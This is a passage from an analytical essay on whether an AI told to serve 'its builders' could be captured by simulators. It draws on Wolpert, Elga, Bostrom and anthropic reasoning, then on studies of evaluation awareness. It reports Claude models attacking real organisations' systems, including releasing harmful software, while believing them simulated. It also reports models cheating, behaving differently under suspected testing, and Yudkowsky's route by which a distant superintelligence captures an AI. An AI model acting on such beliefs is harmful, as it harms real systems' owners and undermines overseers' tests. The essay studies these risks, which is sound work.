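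Wolpert shows that a computer can simulate the universe that contains it without having to simulate itself simulating itself, without end. He uses a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene, which says roughly that a program can use its own complete code as data. Let g(t, w, n) be the state at time t of a universe that starts with surroundings w and with program n on its computer. Kleene's theorem guarantees that there is a program n* which, given w, outputs g(t, w, n*). The computer must finish after time t, because otherwise its memory at time t would have to hold a description of both that memory and the surroundings, which would be longer than the memory.

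If people ran a program like this, there would be two indistinguishable versions of them, one at the computer and one inside it. Wolpert writes that they would be "both the parent and the child", and that it is meaningless to ask which version is really them. An AI in that universe would also exist in two versions. If he is right, "this AI" doesn't single out one version of the AI, and "the ultimate builder of this AI" doesn't single out one version of its builder either.

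One can resist this. The two versions are in different places, so an environment hypothesis can specify which of them the AI is. Also, the simulation always runs late, so it can't have created the outer version, and there is still an outermost set of engineers. In practice the question may hardly matter here, since exact copies of the engineers would want the same things and exact copies of the AI would act the same way.

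Wolpert's other results cause more trouble for the designer. He draws a graph with an arrow from each universe to every universe it can simulate. Several arrows can lead to the same universe, so several groups of beings, unaware of each other, could all be running a simulation of ours, and each would have an equal claim to be its ultimate source. The graph can also contain loops, in which two universes can each simulate the other. An arrow only means that one universe *can* simulate another, so a loop doesn't show that two universes could have created each other. Wolpert finds that a suitable condition on how fast time passes in simulated universes rules out loops. Even then, a chain of simulations can lead down to an indistinguishable copy of the universe where it began. And if the chain of simulators has no top, there is no ultimate builder.

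Wolpert shows that no algorithm can decide, for every universe, whether it could simulate a given one, so an AI couldn't settle the matter by checking possible universes one at a time. All these results concern what is logically possible, and he doesn't claim that our universe satisfies his assumptions. But a designer who writes "the ultimate builder" assumes there is exactly one, and the idea of simulation doesn't guarantee that.

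### Would serving the simulators be a mistake?

It is natural to think that an AI which ends up serving simulators has gone wrong. There is a simple argument that it hasn't:

1. The AI's goal is to serve whoever built it in the world it is actually in.
2. It is actually in a simulation, and the simulators built it.
3. So its goal is to serve the simulators.
4. An AI that serves the beings its goal refers to has made no error of reference.

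On this argument, serving the simulators wouldn't be capture either, because this AI never had anyone else to serve.

The argument looks sound for a laboratory that simulators wrote from scratch. It fails for the copied laboratory because the second premise is false in that case. The original engineers built the model and gave it its goal, so simulators who get the copy to serve them have changed whom it serves. Capture is also possible when the description refers to the right people, as the outsiders who took over the channel showed.

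The argument also does not defend an AI that believes it is in a simulation but is not. Suppose simulators write many AIs from scratch, each with the same evidence as an AI in an unsimulated laboratory, and all of them, including the laboratory AI, conclude that simulators built them. The simulated AIs are right, but the laboratory AI is wrong, even though it followed the same reasoning from the same evidence. If the simulators ran the others to cause this mistake, they have captured the laboratory AI.

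Those engineers might reply that the goal was never open to this reading, because they meant themselves when they wrote "the beings who built this AI", and their meaning fixes whom the phrase refers to. A distinction from Chalmers helps to explain the disagreement. If he is in fact in a simulation, then he has hair, and it is made of bits. But if he isn't, and he considers what would have been true had he been in one, then he would have had only virtual hair. The engineers think of a simulation as something that might have happened but didn't, and the simulated people who resemble them are not the people they meant. The AI has to consider what is true if it is actually in a simulation, because for all it knows it is in one.

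Kaplan's "dthat" would tie the phrase to the world in which the engineers wrote the goal, but the AI would still have to know which world that is. In a full simulation, simulated engineers wrote the same words and meant *themselves*. In a simulated laboratory written from scratch, the simulators wrote the words and attributed them to the engineers, and they may well have meant the AI to serve the simulators. Who wrote the goal and what they meant therefore depend on which hypothesis about the AI's environment is true, so appealing to "what the author meant" doesn't settle whom the phrase refers to.

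More careful wording could help. The engineers might write "the beings in this AI's own space and time who built it", which puts part of their intention into the description. On Chalmers's account, simulators are outside the space and time of the world they create, and he argues that spatial words are tied to the speaker's world, as "hair" is. The description would therefore exclude simulators under every hypothesis, so the AI wouldn't need to know which one is true. In the copied laboratory, the description would refer to nobody, since the original engineers are also outside the AI's space and time.

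Simulators could also influence the AI without being the people its description refers to, because they can decide what the people in a simulated world want. If they want the AI to copy its files to an outside server, they can run a world in which the engineers built the AI and want the files copied. In the formula for expected utility, r(h) would then be the engineers, as the designers intended, but V_r(h) would still give a higher value to the action the simulators chose.

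## How likely an AI should think it is that it is simulated

An AI that may be in a simulation must estimate how likely that is before it can calculate the expected utility of any action. Evidence can't fully settle this, because a laboratory AI and its simulated copies all have the same evidence. Even an AI that knew exactly how many copies there were wouldn't know whether it was the original or one of them. Philosophers call this self-locating uncertainty.

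### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga imagines that Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable battlestation on the moon when he receives a letter from the Philosophy Defense Force. The Force explains that it has created a duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of the battlestation. Dup's experiences match Dr. Evil's at every moment, so Dup is reading the letter too. The Force will treat Dup well if he surrenders within ten minutes and torture him if he doesn't. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never misleads anyone.

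Elga argues that Dr. Evil should surrender, because he can no longer be sure that he is Dr. Evil. If he were sure, he might ignore the letter, since nobody can reach the real Dr. Evil and he doesn't care what happens to duplicates. But he knows that Dup also remembers growing up as an evil mastermind, and that Dup's memory is misleading, so he can't use his own memory to work out which of them he is.

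Elga compares him to O'Leary, who is locked in the trunk of his car overnight. O'Leary knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that by 2:00 he will have forgotten the first awakening. When he wakes at 1:00, he doesn't remember an earlier awakening, but he wouldn't remember one at 2:00 either, so he should be unsure what time it is.

Elga proposes an indifference principle to determine how unsure someone should be. It applies to fully specific predicaments, each made up of a possible world and a particular person and time in it. For an AI, an environment hypothesis describes such a predicament. Two predicaments should get equal probability if they belong to the same possible world and the people in them couldn't tell them apart. O'Leary should therefore give 1:00 and 2:00 a probability of one half each. Dr. Evil should think he is as likely to be Dup as Dr. Evil, and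 he should give up because his plans aren't worth that risk of torture.

Elga's principle applies only to predicaments within a single possible world. He thinks it would be absurd to give equal probability to *all* indistinguishable predicaments, because then you would have to think that being a brain in a vat was as likely as your ordinary life. An AI that follows his principle doesn't have to worry just because somebody could simulate it. But if it is certain that a million simulated copies exist alongside one laboratory original, it must think it is a million times more likely to be simulated than to be the original.

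Elga is not entirely comfortable with his conclusion, because it might make the fate of the Earth depend on who makes more brains in vats. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by installing hundreds of them beforehand, each with experiences like his own and each facing torture if it *did* surrender. The Force could have answered with thousands, and Dr. Evil with millions. An AI's engineers could enter a similar race by running extra copies of the AI themselves, but they would lose to anyone with much more computing power.

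### The argument from a coin toss

Dr. Evil could be unsure who he is without the two probabilities being equal. Elga argues for equality with a case about a man called Al. While Al sleeps, researchers toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads, and they duplicate him whatever the result. In the morning, Al and the duplicate wake up unable to tell which of them they are. Each has four possibilities to consider: heads and he is Al (HA), heads and he is the duplicate (HD), tails and he is Al (TA), and tails and he is the duplicate (TD). Elga makes three claims:

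1. The probability of heads is 0.1.
2. It is still 0.1 on the assumption that he is Al, because the coin had no effect on the duplication.
3. It is still 0.1 on the assumption that either HA or TD is true.

By claim 2, TA is nine times as probable as HA. By claim 3, TD is also nine times as probable as HA, so TA and TD are equally probable. By claim 1, the probability of tails is 0.9, so TA and TD are 0.45 each. HA is then 0.05, and so is HD. The probability that he is Al is therefore 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5.

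To defend claim 3, the controversial one, Elga changes the story so that only one person wakes up. After heads, the researchers put the duplicate into a coma, and after tails they put Al into one. Whoever wakes knows that either HA or TD is true. Elga argues that this person learns nothing about the coin from waking, since somebody was going to wake up in exactly this state either way. Al had expected to end up in the coma, but if he could trust his memories and announce with relief that he had made it, the duplicate would be just as entitled to do so after tails.

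Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021) object that the argument is circular because Elga's analysis of the coma case relies on an assertion he could justify only by assuming the indifference principle.

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, thinks Al does learn something when he wakes, namely that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. Weatherson compares Al to Jane, whose friend Mack rolls a fair die to choose which horse to bet on in a six-horse race. Jane gives each number on the die a probability of one sixth, but she knows nothing about the horses and has no comparable basis for giving any of them a probability of winning. Then she learns that Mack has won. She now knows that the die landed on 2 if and only if horse 2 won, so she can't be more precise about the die than she is about the horse. Similarly, Al's probability for heads may become as vague as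 his opinion about who he is. He has no reason to raise or lower it, but Weatherson denies that this is a reason to keep it at exactly 10%.

### What Weatherson's objections leave standing

Weatherson mainly objects that Elga confuses risk with uncertainty. A roulette player faces risk, because she has good reason to give each slot a particular probability. Someone wondering whether there will be a nuclear attack on an American city this century faces uncertainty, because nothing justifies an exact probability. Weatherson thinks Dr. Evil faces uncertainty too. The indifference principle turns his ignorance about who he is into a precise probability of one half, and he then bases an enormous decision on that number.

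The indifference principle also has a problem when the number of duplicates is infinite. Suppose Morgan learns that she is one of infinitely many duplicates, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. If every number is equally likely to be hers, each must have probability zero, because infinitely many equal probabilities above zero would add up to more than one. But infinitely many zeros add up to zero, and Morgan is certain that she has some number. This violates countable additivity, a rule of standard probability theory. Defenders of the principle can give up that rule, as a few distinguished theorists have done for other reasons. Weatherson finds the rule more plausible than the principle.

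Weatherson also points out that Elga assumes a particular view of evidence. Some philosophers hold that what a person sees is part of their evidence, so a man who sees his hands has evidence that a brain in a vat lacks, even if the brain can't tell the difference. On this view, a laboratory AI that observes its engineers might have better evidence than a simulated AI that only seems to observe them. Weatherson doesn't expect this to persuade Elga, who presumably rejects such views. The obvious objection is that a simulated AI would be just as confident and would be wrong, but engineers who want the laboratory AI to keep serving them might accept that.

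Weatherson keeps the symmetry that makes the principle attractive. In his view, a rational person may have a range of probabilities for a claim, and if two predicaments are indistinguishable, their ranges must match. Dr. Evil could give both "I am Dr. Evil" and "I am Dup" a range from 0.2 to 0.8, or even from 0 to 1. With a million copies, the AI would have to treat them all alike, but it could still keep the full range for "I am the original", so a simulator couldn't make it confident that it is a copy just by running more of them.

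A range of probabilities doesn't always determine what the AI should do. In the earlier example, an AI that used raw values copied the engineers' files out if the other party's world had a probability above one in six. If its range is 0.2 to 0.8, every value favours copying. If its range is 0 to 1, some values favour copying and others don't, so the designers have to add a rule. They could tell it to stay with the engineers unless the whole range favours copying. If they instead tell it to avoid the worst possible outcome, it will, like a frightened Dr. Evil, surrender to whoever makes the worst threat.

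### The simulation argument

Dr. Evil learns about Dup from a reliable letter. An AI is unlikely to have such definite evidence, so it needs some other reason to think that simulated copies exist. The philosopher Nick Bostrom offered one in 2003, though he was writing about humans. Carlsmith (2022) reconstructs Bostrom's argument in detail in *A Stranger Priority?*.

Bostrom assumes that a suitable computer program could have conscious experiences like ours, and that a technologically mature civilisation could run enormous numbers of such programs with a tiny part of its computing power. He then argues that at least one of these is true:

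1. Almost no civilisations at our stage go on to reach technological maturity.
2. Almost no mature civilisations devote a significant part of their resources to simulating people like their ancestors.
3. Almost all observers with experiences like ours are in simulations.

The reasoning is mostly arithmetic. Let p be the fraction of civilisations that reach maturity, i the fraction of those that run ancestor simulations, and N the average number that each of these runs. If a simulation contains about as many people as a civilisation has before maturity, the simulated fraction of all observers like us is

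f = piN / (piN + 1)

If one civilisation in a hundred reaches maturity, and one in a hundred of those runs a million simulations, then piN is 100 and f is about 0.99. When N is huge, f is small only if p or i is almost zero.

Bostrom then says that if we knew the fraction f, and nothing about our experiences suggested that we were more or less likely than others to be simulated, our probability of being simulated should also be f. He concludes that we should be confident that at least one of the three alternatives is true, but not that we are in a simulation. Carlsmith reports that Bostrom once put the probability that we are simulated at around 20%, but has since declined to give a number.

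The formula for the fraction of people who are simulated can fail if civilisations differ in size. Carlsmith imagines one civilisation with ten people that runs 1,000 simulations of ten people each, and another with a billion people that runs none. The formula gives a simulated fraction of 500/501, but the true figure is about one in 100,000.

Two other objections concern the evidence. If we are simulated, what we have learned about computers may be true only of our simulated world, so we may be unable to infer from it what the simulators can do. It also seems selective to trust our evidence about computing power while doubting our evidence that nobody is simulating us. Carlsmith thinks these objections may be answerable, but he prefers an argument that doesn't start from computing power. Its first premise is that if you know only that you have experiences of a certain broad kind, and that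 most people with such experiences are simulated, you should think you are probably simulated. Its second premise is that adding the rest of your evidence shouldn't change that probability, as long as you still suppose that most such people are simulated.

This argument covers more cases than Bostrom's. Carlsmith applies it to a world in which most people who seem to live early in their civilisation's history are simulated squid-people. You can see that you have arms rather than tentacles, so you aren't one of them. He argues that you still can't be confident that you are an unsimulated human, because before looking at your arms you had no reason to think that humans would simulate squid-people rather than the other way round.

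In *Are You a Sim?*, Weatherson objects to inferring what you are like from what most observers are like. Suppose Rat remembers an evening when she stubbed her toe while listening to bootleg recordings, drinking beer and watching baseball. Weatherson calls anyone a "suman" who is either a human who has had an evening like that or a simulated person who hasn't. If most observers are simulated, most are also sumans, because hardly anybody has had such an evening. By the same reasoning, then, Rat should think she is probably simulated and probably a suman. But a simulated suman never had that evening, and Rat knows that she did. Defenders of this reasoning have to explain why it works for "simulated" but not for "suman", and Weatherson finds no formal difference between the two words that explains it. He concludes that Rat may rationally be very confident that she is human, even if she knows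 that most people like her aren't.

This protects an AI from simulations that merely resemble its situation. It helps less against a simulator who reproduces the AI's evidence exactly, because then the AI has no memory that the copies lack. That case falls under Elga's principle. An AI is also easier to copy exactly than a person, because it is already a computer program.

### Two ways of counting observers

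Elga's principle covers how an AI should divide its probability among the copies in one possible world, but not how likely that world is compared with another that contains fewer copies. Philosophers have two main rules for comparing such worlds, and they can give very different results.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were picked at random from your reference class, the group of observers you count as relevantly like you. You multiply the prior probability of each world by the *fraction* of that group who have your evidence. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you multiply it instead by the *number* of observers who have your evidence, so your existence counts in favour of worlds with many observers like you. In both cases, you then rescale the results to add up to one.

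Suppose an AI considers two worlds. World A has a prior probability of 0.999 and contains one AI with its evidence. World B has a prior probability of 0.001 and contains one laboratory AI and a million simulated ones, all with that same evidence.

Under SIA, world A gets a weight of 0.999 × 1, or 0.999, and world B gets 0.001 × 1,000,001, or about 1,000. After rescaling, world B has a probability of about 0.999. Almost all the AIs in world B are simulated, so the AI is about 99.9% sure that it is simulated.

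Under SSA, if the reference class contains only these AIs, everyone in the class has the same evidence in both worlds. The fraction of the class with the AI's evidence is therefore one in each world, so the prior probabilities don't change. World B's probability is still 0.001, and the AI's probability of being simulated is just under 0.001.

SSA gives different results if the reference class is larger. Suppose both worlds also contain ten billion unsimulated humans, who count as observers but don't have the AI's evidence. About one observer in ten billion has that evidence in world A, compared with about one in ten thousand in world B. The AI's evidence is then much more likely in world B, and SSA agrees closely with SIA. But if every simulation also contains ten billion simulated humans who count as observers, the fraction is again the same in both worlds.

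| Rule | Who counts as an observer | Probability of being simulated |
|---|---|---|
| SIA | Any group that includes these AIs | About 0.999 |
| SSA | Only these AIs | About 0.001 |
| SSA | These AIs and ten billion unsimulated humans | About 0.999 |
| SSA | These AIs and ten billion humans in every simulation and outside | About 0.001 |

An AI's exposure to capture therefore depends on whether it uses SIA or SSA, and on its reference class, which its designers may never have noticed choosing. If world B contains n simulated copies, an AI that uses SIA assigns a probability of n/(1,000 + n) to being simulated. This exceeds one in six, the threshold from the example with raw values, when there are more than 200 copies, and one half when there are more than 1,000. An AI that uses SSA with the narrow reference class assigns a probability below 0.001 however many copies there are. If the class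 also includes unsimulated humans, a simulator gets a better result from low-compute simulations that leave people out.

Carlsmith argues that SIA is a better rule than SSA, although it would be convenient if SSA with a narrow reference class were clearly correct. The most prominent objection to SIA is the Presumptuous Philosopher. In this case, physicists have two theories that fit the data equally well, but one implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. The philosopher tells them not to bother with the experiment that would decide between the theories, because the one with more observers is almost certainly true. Carlsmith thinks we should consider accepting this conclusion, since SSA has serious problems of its own and attempts to find a better rule tend to run into the same problem. The AI that uses SIA in the example reasons as the philosopher does. It started out 99.9%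 confident in world A and changed its mind without seeing anything that would be surprising in world A.

Carlsmith also doubts that anyone can apply SIA to the actual universe. Other researchers have argued that SIA favours worlds in which a powerful civilisation devotes vast resources to simulating people at our stage of history. He replies that it would favour even more strongly a world whose inhabitants were obsessed with simulating this exact moment of your life. This reasoning has no natural stopping point. Suppose the AI gives a world with n copies of itself a prior probability proportional to 1/n². SIA multiplies this by n, which leaves 1/n, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the AI can't rescale the probabilities to add up to one. If the AI gives any prior probability to infinitely many copies, SIA seems to make it certain that there are infinitely many. The AI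 then has to compare the number of simulated copies with the number of unsimulated ones, and both may be infinite.

### Could an AI learn that it isn't simulated?

An AI that wrongly believed it was in a simulation might learn from experience that it was not. Paul Christiano (2015) makes this case in an exchange with Yudkowsky on Arbital, which began with the worry that distant superintelligences might simulate an AI in order to influence it. He distinguishes a weak form of the problem from a strong one. In the weak form, the AI's beliefs about simulations lead to a few errors, which people correct, so the total damage is limited. He warns that even a few errors could be serious, because they might occur in every prediction system at once and last until a human intervenes. In the strong form, the AI is 99.999% sure that it is in a simulation and could make tens of thousands of errors. Christiano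 would call that a failure of learning, because a competent learner that had wrongly predicted a hundred times that it was in a simulation should generalize from those mistakes.

This could happen quickly. Suppose the AI starts out 99.999% confident that it is in a simulation, which is odds of 99,999 to 1. Suppose also that it thinks a simulation would have a one-half chance each day of visibly departing from normal life, for example through a message from the simulators. Each uneventful day then halves the odds. After 17 such days the AI thinks it is probably not in a simulation, and after a hundred it is almost certain.

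Yudkowsky questioned whether the AI's belief was an error. If a distant superintelligence could gain influence over the AI only by actually running millions of simulations, he would expect it to run them, since simulating such an early AI would take very little of its computing power. Most of the AIs with this evidence would then be simulated, and a method that corrects only false beliefs would leave the belief in place. The simulations also needn't depart from normal life until the one decision that matters to the simulators. Until then, each day's events would be equally likely inside and outside a simulation, so they wouldn't change the odds that the AI is simulated. A simulator who interfered more often would do worse. If it started with a million copies and visibly interrupted half of the remaining ones each day, only about one would still share the laboratory AI's evidence after 20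 days.

Christiano answered that an AI makes a critical learning failure if it starts by treating all observers with its evidence as equally likely to be itself. He thought that calling its belief "true" or "false" took too much philosophy for granted. He pointed out that AIXI, the ideal agent described earlier, doesn't count observers this way. It competes with every predictor, including some quite simple ones that reject the simulation argument, and gives each an initial probability that depends on the length of the predictor's program. Christiano left open whether AIXI would be 50% or 99.999% sure that it was in a simulation. He claimed only that its probability would stay below a figure with more than twenty nines.

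Such a limit would stop simulators from pushing the AI ever closer to certainty by adding copies. On its own it offers little protection, because even 50% is far above the one-in-six probability at which the AI in the example copied the files. The AI also has to survive its mistakes to learn from them, and a single mistake could be enough to hand over control.

Much of the disagreement is about whose success matters. Suppose a million and one AIs have the same evidence, and all but one are simulated. If an AI wants most of them to be right, it should believe that it is simulated. But the engineers in the laboratory care about the one that isn't simulated, so they would prefer an AI that always assumes it is in the laboratory, even though that makes the other million wrong.

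### Choosing a policy instead

Some theorists avoid the question of how likely one is to be a copy. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, did this in anthropic decision theory, which he proposed in 2011. The agent assigns probabilities only to whole worlds and doesn't adjust them for the number of observers in each. It then identifies all the decisions that will match its own because the same reasoning produces them, and chooses as if it controlled them all.

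In the two-world example, every AI has the same evidence, so they will all follow the same policy. They can all serve the engineers, or they can all serve the simulators. Count it as a success worth 1 whenever an AI serves whoever actually built it, and suppose that the simulators built the simulated ones. If the AIs serve the engineers, there is one success in world A and one in world B. If they serve the simulators, there are none in world A and a million in world B. The better policy depends on how the goal adds up these successes:

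| How the goal counts successes | Policy of serving the engineers | Policy of serving the simulators |
|---|---|---|
| Add them up | 1 | 1,000 |
| Take the average over all the AIs in each world | About 0.999 | About 0.001 |

An AI that adds up successes acts much as it would under SIA, and one that takes the average acts much as it would under SSA with the narrow reference class. Armstrong's approach therefore moves the disagreement between the two rules from the AI's beliefs into its goal, where the designers can settle it by deciding what they want instead of by solving a problem about probability. If they choose the average, no number of simulated copies can make world B count for more than its prior probability of 0.001.

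A policy can also protect Dr. Evil. Before the letter arrives, he knows who he is and could commit himself to ignoring any threat against a duplicate. He loses nothing he cares about by doing this, since only Dup will suffer for it. When the letter comes, he can accept Elga's probability of one half and still refuse. An AI told to serve "the beings who built this AI" may never have had the chance to make such a commitment. If simulators could have produced its whole history, it never knew who its builders were and so could not have committed itself to them earlier. Its designers would have to build the commitment in.

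## How present AI systems judge whether their surroundings are real

A language model can't be certain whether a request comes from a customer or from a researcher who is testing it, because both arrive as text. Developers test models with invented emails, files and whole companies, which look much like the real ones the models encounter in use. Researchers call the ability to tell a test from real use evaluation awareness. An AI that may be in a simulation faces a similar problem, but in these tests the researchers know which requests are real and can check how often the model judges correctly.

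### Sorting tests from real use

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had 12 models judge whether transcripts came from tests or real use. The transcripts came from a collection of 746 (413 from tests and 333 from real use), which included short chats and long coding sessions. After each transcript, the model answered up to five questions, such as whether the conversation came from a benchmark or a live product. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

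The researchers measured accuracy by how often a randomly chosen test scores higher than a randomly chosen real conversation, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Accuracy ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best.

The models relied partly on poor cues. In a side experiment with six models, all six rated real conversations as more lifelike when Claude Opus 4.5 had written the replies than when any other model had. Which model wrote the replies accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores, although it has nothing to do with whether the user was real. Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their results concern what a model can do when someone raises the question, and a model in the middle of a task may never check.

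### What a model represents and what it says

A model might also recognise a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs of this inside six models whose weights anyone can download. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study. One prompt in each pair told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences in the model's internal activity between the two prompts to get a direction running from "test" to "real use".

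They then checked where 100 messages from real users and 100 questions from an honesty test fell along this direction. At the best layer of each model, the direction separated the two groups with an accuracy above 0.7 on the scale just described. Users' messages also differ from test questions in style and subject, which may explain some of the separation. But another AI model read 3,000 honesty-test answers from each model and found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of them. The internal measure was also almost useless for predicting which answers would mention a test. In three of the four models that Heidari and colleagues tried to influence, pushing the internal activity towards "test" clearly made such mentions more common, so the direction has some effect on what a model writes.

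Models that write out their reasoning can mention tests far more often. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Apollo found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in one kind of test. Li and colleagues also cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of such statements rose from 20% to 80% during training. The model may have become better at noticing tests, or only more likely to mention them. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

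Anthropic's newest figures, for Claude Mythos 5.2, don't rely on what the model says. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains the method. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states examines each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 on 43% of its transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

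cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no indication of how the choices changed, so a reader can't tell whether Mythos 5.2 behaves better or worse when it suspects a test. The audits are also all tests. The 43% therefore counts occasions when the model was right, and we can't use it to estimate how often a model mistakes real use for a test.

### What the model thinks the test is for

OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in a safety test with their behaviour in similar real situations. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the test examined whether models respect warnings they come across while working, and the real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Depending on the model, the written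 reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

Even the lowest of those error rates could produce many false beliefs, because real use is far more common than testing once a model is on sale. If one case in a hundred is a test and the model achieves the best figure in each range, then out of 10,000 cases it would correctly label about 84 as tests and wrongly label about 455 as tests, so more than four in five of those labels would be wrong. The true share may well be lower, since the real cases in the study all resembled a safety test and were probably more likely to be mistaken for tests than ordinary work is.

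All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, although a model might be expected to behave better when it thinks someone is checking. This is probably because many of them misjudged what the test was for. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting prompt injection. A model that thinks a warning is planted text, with no principal behind it, has a reason to ignore it.

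Hsu and Arnesen also changed the models' beliefs directly. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its success rate, but telling it the right or the wrong purpose changed that rate substantially, in opposite directions. So the belief "this is a test" was too vague to affect what the models did, and they responded instead to the more detailed account of who wanted what. The test cases matched real ones only approximately, and six models from one company are a small sample. Still, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that the test remained informative, since models that did better in it also tended to do better in real use.

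A small experiment on newer Anthropic models gave a different result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts a model to cheat and added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The added line hints at what the benchmark measures, so the drop may not conflict with OpenAI's finding. peralice also found that Fable 5.2 cheated on a task that nobody had designed as a trap, but calls the work very tentative because it took only a couple of days.

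### Real organisations taken for part of an exercise

In those studies, mistaking a real situation for a test mostly risked little harm. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes cases where the same mistake had serious consequences. Anthropic had asked Claude models to break into a machine in an invented scenario and retrieve hidden information. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company whose environment it was using, the models could reach the internet, and they gained access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic found this in six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed.

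Most of the time, the models thought the real systems were part of the exercise. But the three incidents involved three different models, which differed in what they believed once there were signs that their targets were real.

In the first incident, the evaluators had given their fictional company a name that a real company was also using on its website. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the fictional one, found the real one and assumed that it was the intended target. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on. Anthropic says the model assumed the real system was part of the challenge, though its account of the individual runs mentions this reasoning in only two. Believing it was in a simulation therefore doesn't fully explain the model's behaviour, since it came to recognise that the system was real and, in at least those two runs, was mistaken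 about what its instructions covered.

In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 released harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. Early in the run, it had concluded that if the internet was real, this would be a real and unacceptable attack. It then persuaded itself that the environment was staged, because it didn't recognise the genuine organisations vouching for the security of its connections and took the date on the systems, 2026, as proof.

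The date was correct. A model learns from text gathered before its release, so the true date will often be later than anything it has read about, and a late date is no more likely in a staged environment than in the real world. Mythos 5 never returned to the question. When automated scanners started to install the software, it took them for scripted actors, but its belief would have fitted about as well if nothing had installed it. Evidence can't correct a model's belief that it is in a simulation if the model explains each new event as something its designers would have included.

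The third model, which Anthropic was using only for internal research, also began by treating real machines as simulated. Later it noticed that the system it had entered belonged to an account with no connection to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped. Anthropic would have liked the model to stop sooner. Although the newest model behaved best, Anthropic warns against inferring a trend from three incidents that were not a controlled comparison. Most of what is publicly known about the models' reasoning comes from Anthropic, which was planning an independent review by METR when it published its description of the incidents.

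These incidents show that present systems form beliefs about where they are, act on those beliefs and can be badly wrong, and why being fairly confident of being in a simulation isn't enough to justify going ahead. Suppose success in the exercise has a value of 1 and an attack on a real organisation has a value of -1,000. Going ahead then has a positive expected value only if the probability that the target is real is below 1 in 1,001, so a model that was 99% sure it was in a simulation should still stop. Anthropic similarly advises in its constitution for Claude, which cheema quotes, that it is "prudent to behave as if the consequences may be real". Anthropic accordingly judged that Mythos 5 had gone too far whatever it believed about its surroundings.

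The models' false belief began with a statement in the prompt, which they had good reason to trust. This was not capture, because nobody was trying to change whom the models served, and Anthropic saw no sign that any model was pursuing its own goal. But someone who gained control of the prompt could make the same statement on purpose.

### From tests to simulators

These results are not evidence that present models are close to serving simulators. The developer or people it has hired create the tests, so "the beings who built this AI" refers to the same people whether or not the model is being tested. A definition that identifies people by channel is less stable. If a model had the goal of serving "the people on this channel", deciding that a conversation was a test would change who that phrase refers to from a customer to an evaluator, although an ordinary evaluator is hardly the kind of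 stranger that designers worry about.

The skill researchers have measured would also be of little use against a careful simulator. OpenAI reports that more capable models are better at spotting inconsistent replies from software tools, made-up data and obstacles that seem deliberate. These are flaws in the work of human engineers with limited time. A simulator that reproduced an AI's evidence exactly would leave no such flaws. The AI could then suspect it only on general grounds, such as by estimating how many copies of itself exist and assuming it is equally likely to be any of them. None of these studies reports a model reasoning this way about a distant simulator or deciding to serve one, but their designers weren't looking for that.

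## How a distant superintelligence could change whom an AI serves

Yudkowsky argued on Arbital that an AI could come to serve a superintelligence that had never contacted it. The superintelligence might live in a galaxy too far away for any signal to reach us, or in another universe. Its influence would come from the AI's own reasoning about where it is. In steps, the argument is:

1. The AI reasons about what causes its inputs, and one possible cause is a simulation on someone else's computer.
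2. It also reasons about distant superintelligences, and it thinks some of them care what happens in our part of the universe.
3. Such a superintelligence would gain by simulating many AIs that ours can't tell apart from itself, because the simulations cost far less than control of our AI is worth.
4. The AI therefore expects these simulations to exist and concludes that it is probably in one.
5. Its goal depends on its most probable environment, as it does if the goal contains a pointer.
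6. It therefore serves whoever fits the pointer in the simulation, and the superintelligence decides who that is.

The prize in step 3 could be very large. If an AI on Earth became superintelligent, it might eventually control much of our future light cone, which is every place and time that something leaving Earth today could reach. Simulating the same AI in its early days would use a tiny part of that. Step 4 depends on how the AI counts observers, and it works under SIA. In step 6, the AI might end up serving the simulators, or simulated engineers whose wishes the simulators choose.

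Yudkowsky's example for step 5 is the DWIM design, which has a pointer to the programmers at the keyboard. He thinks designers who build such an AI enter a security contest with a superintelligence, and that they should avoid this if at all possible.

### Influence without a signal

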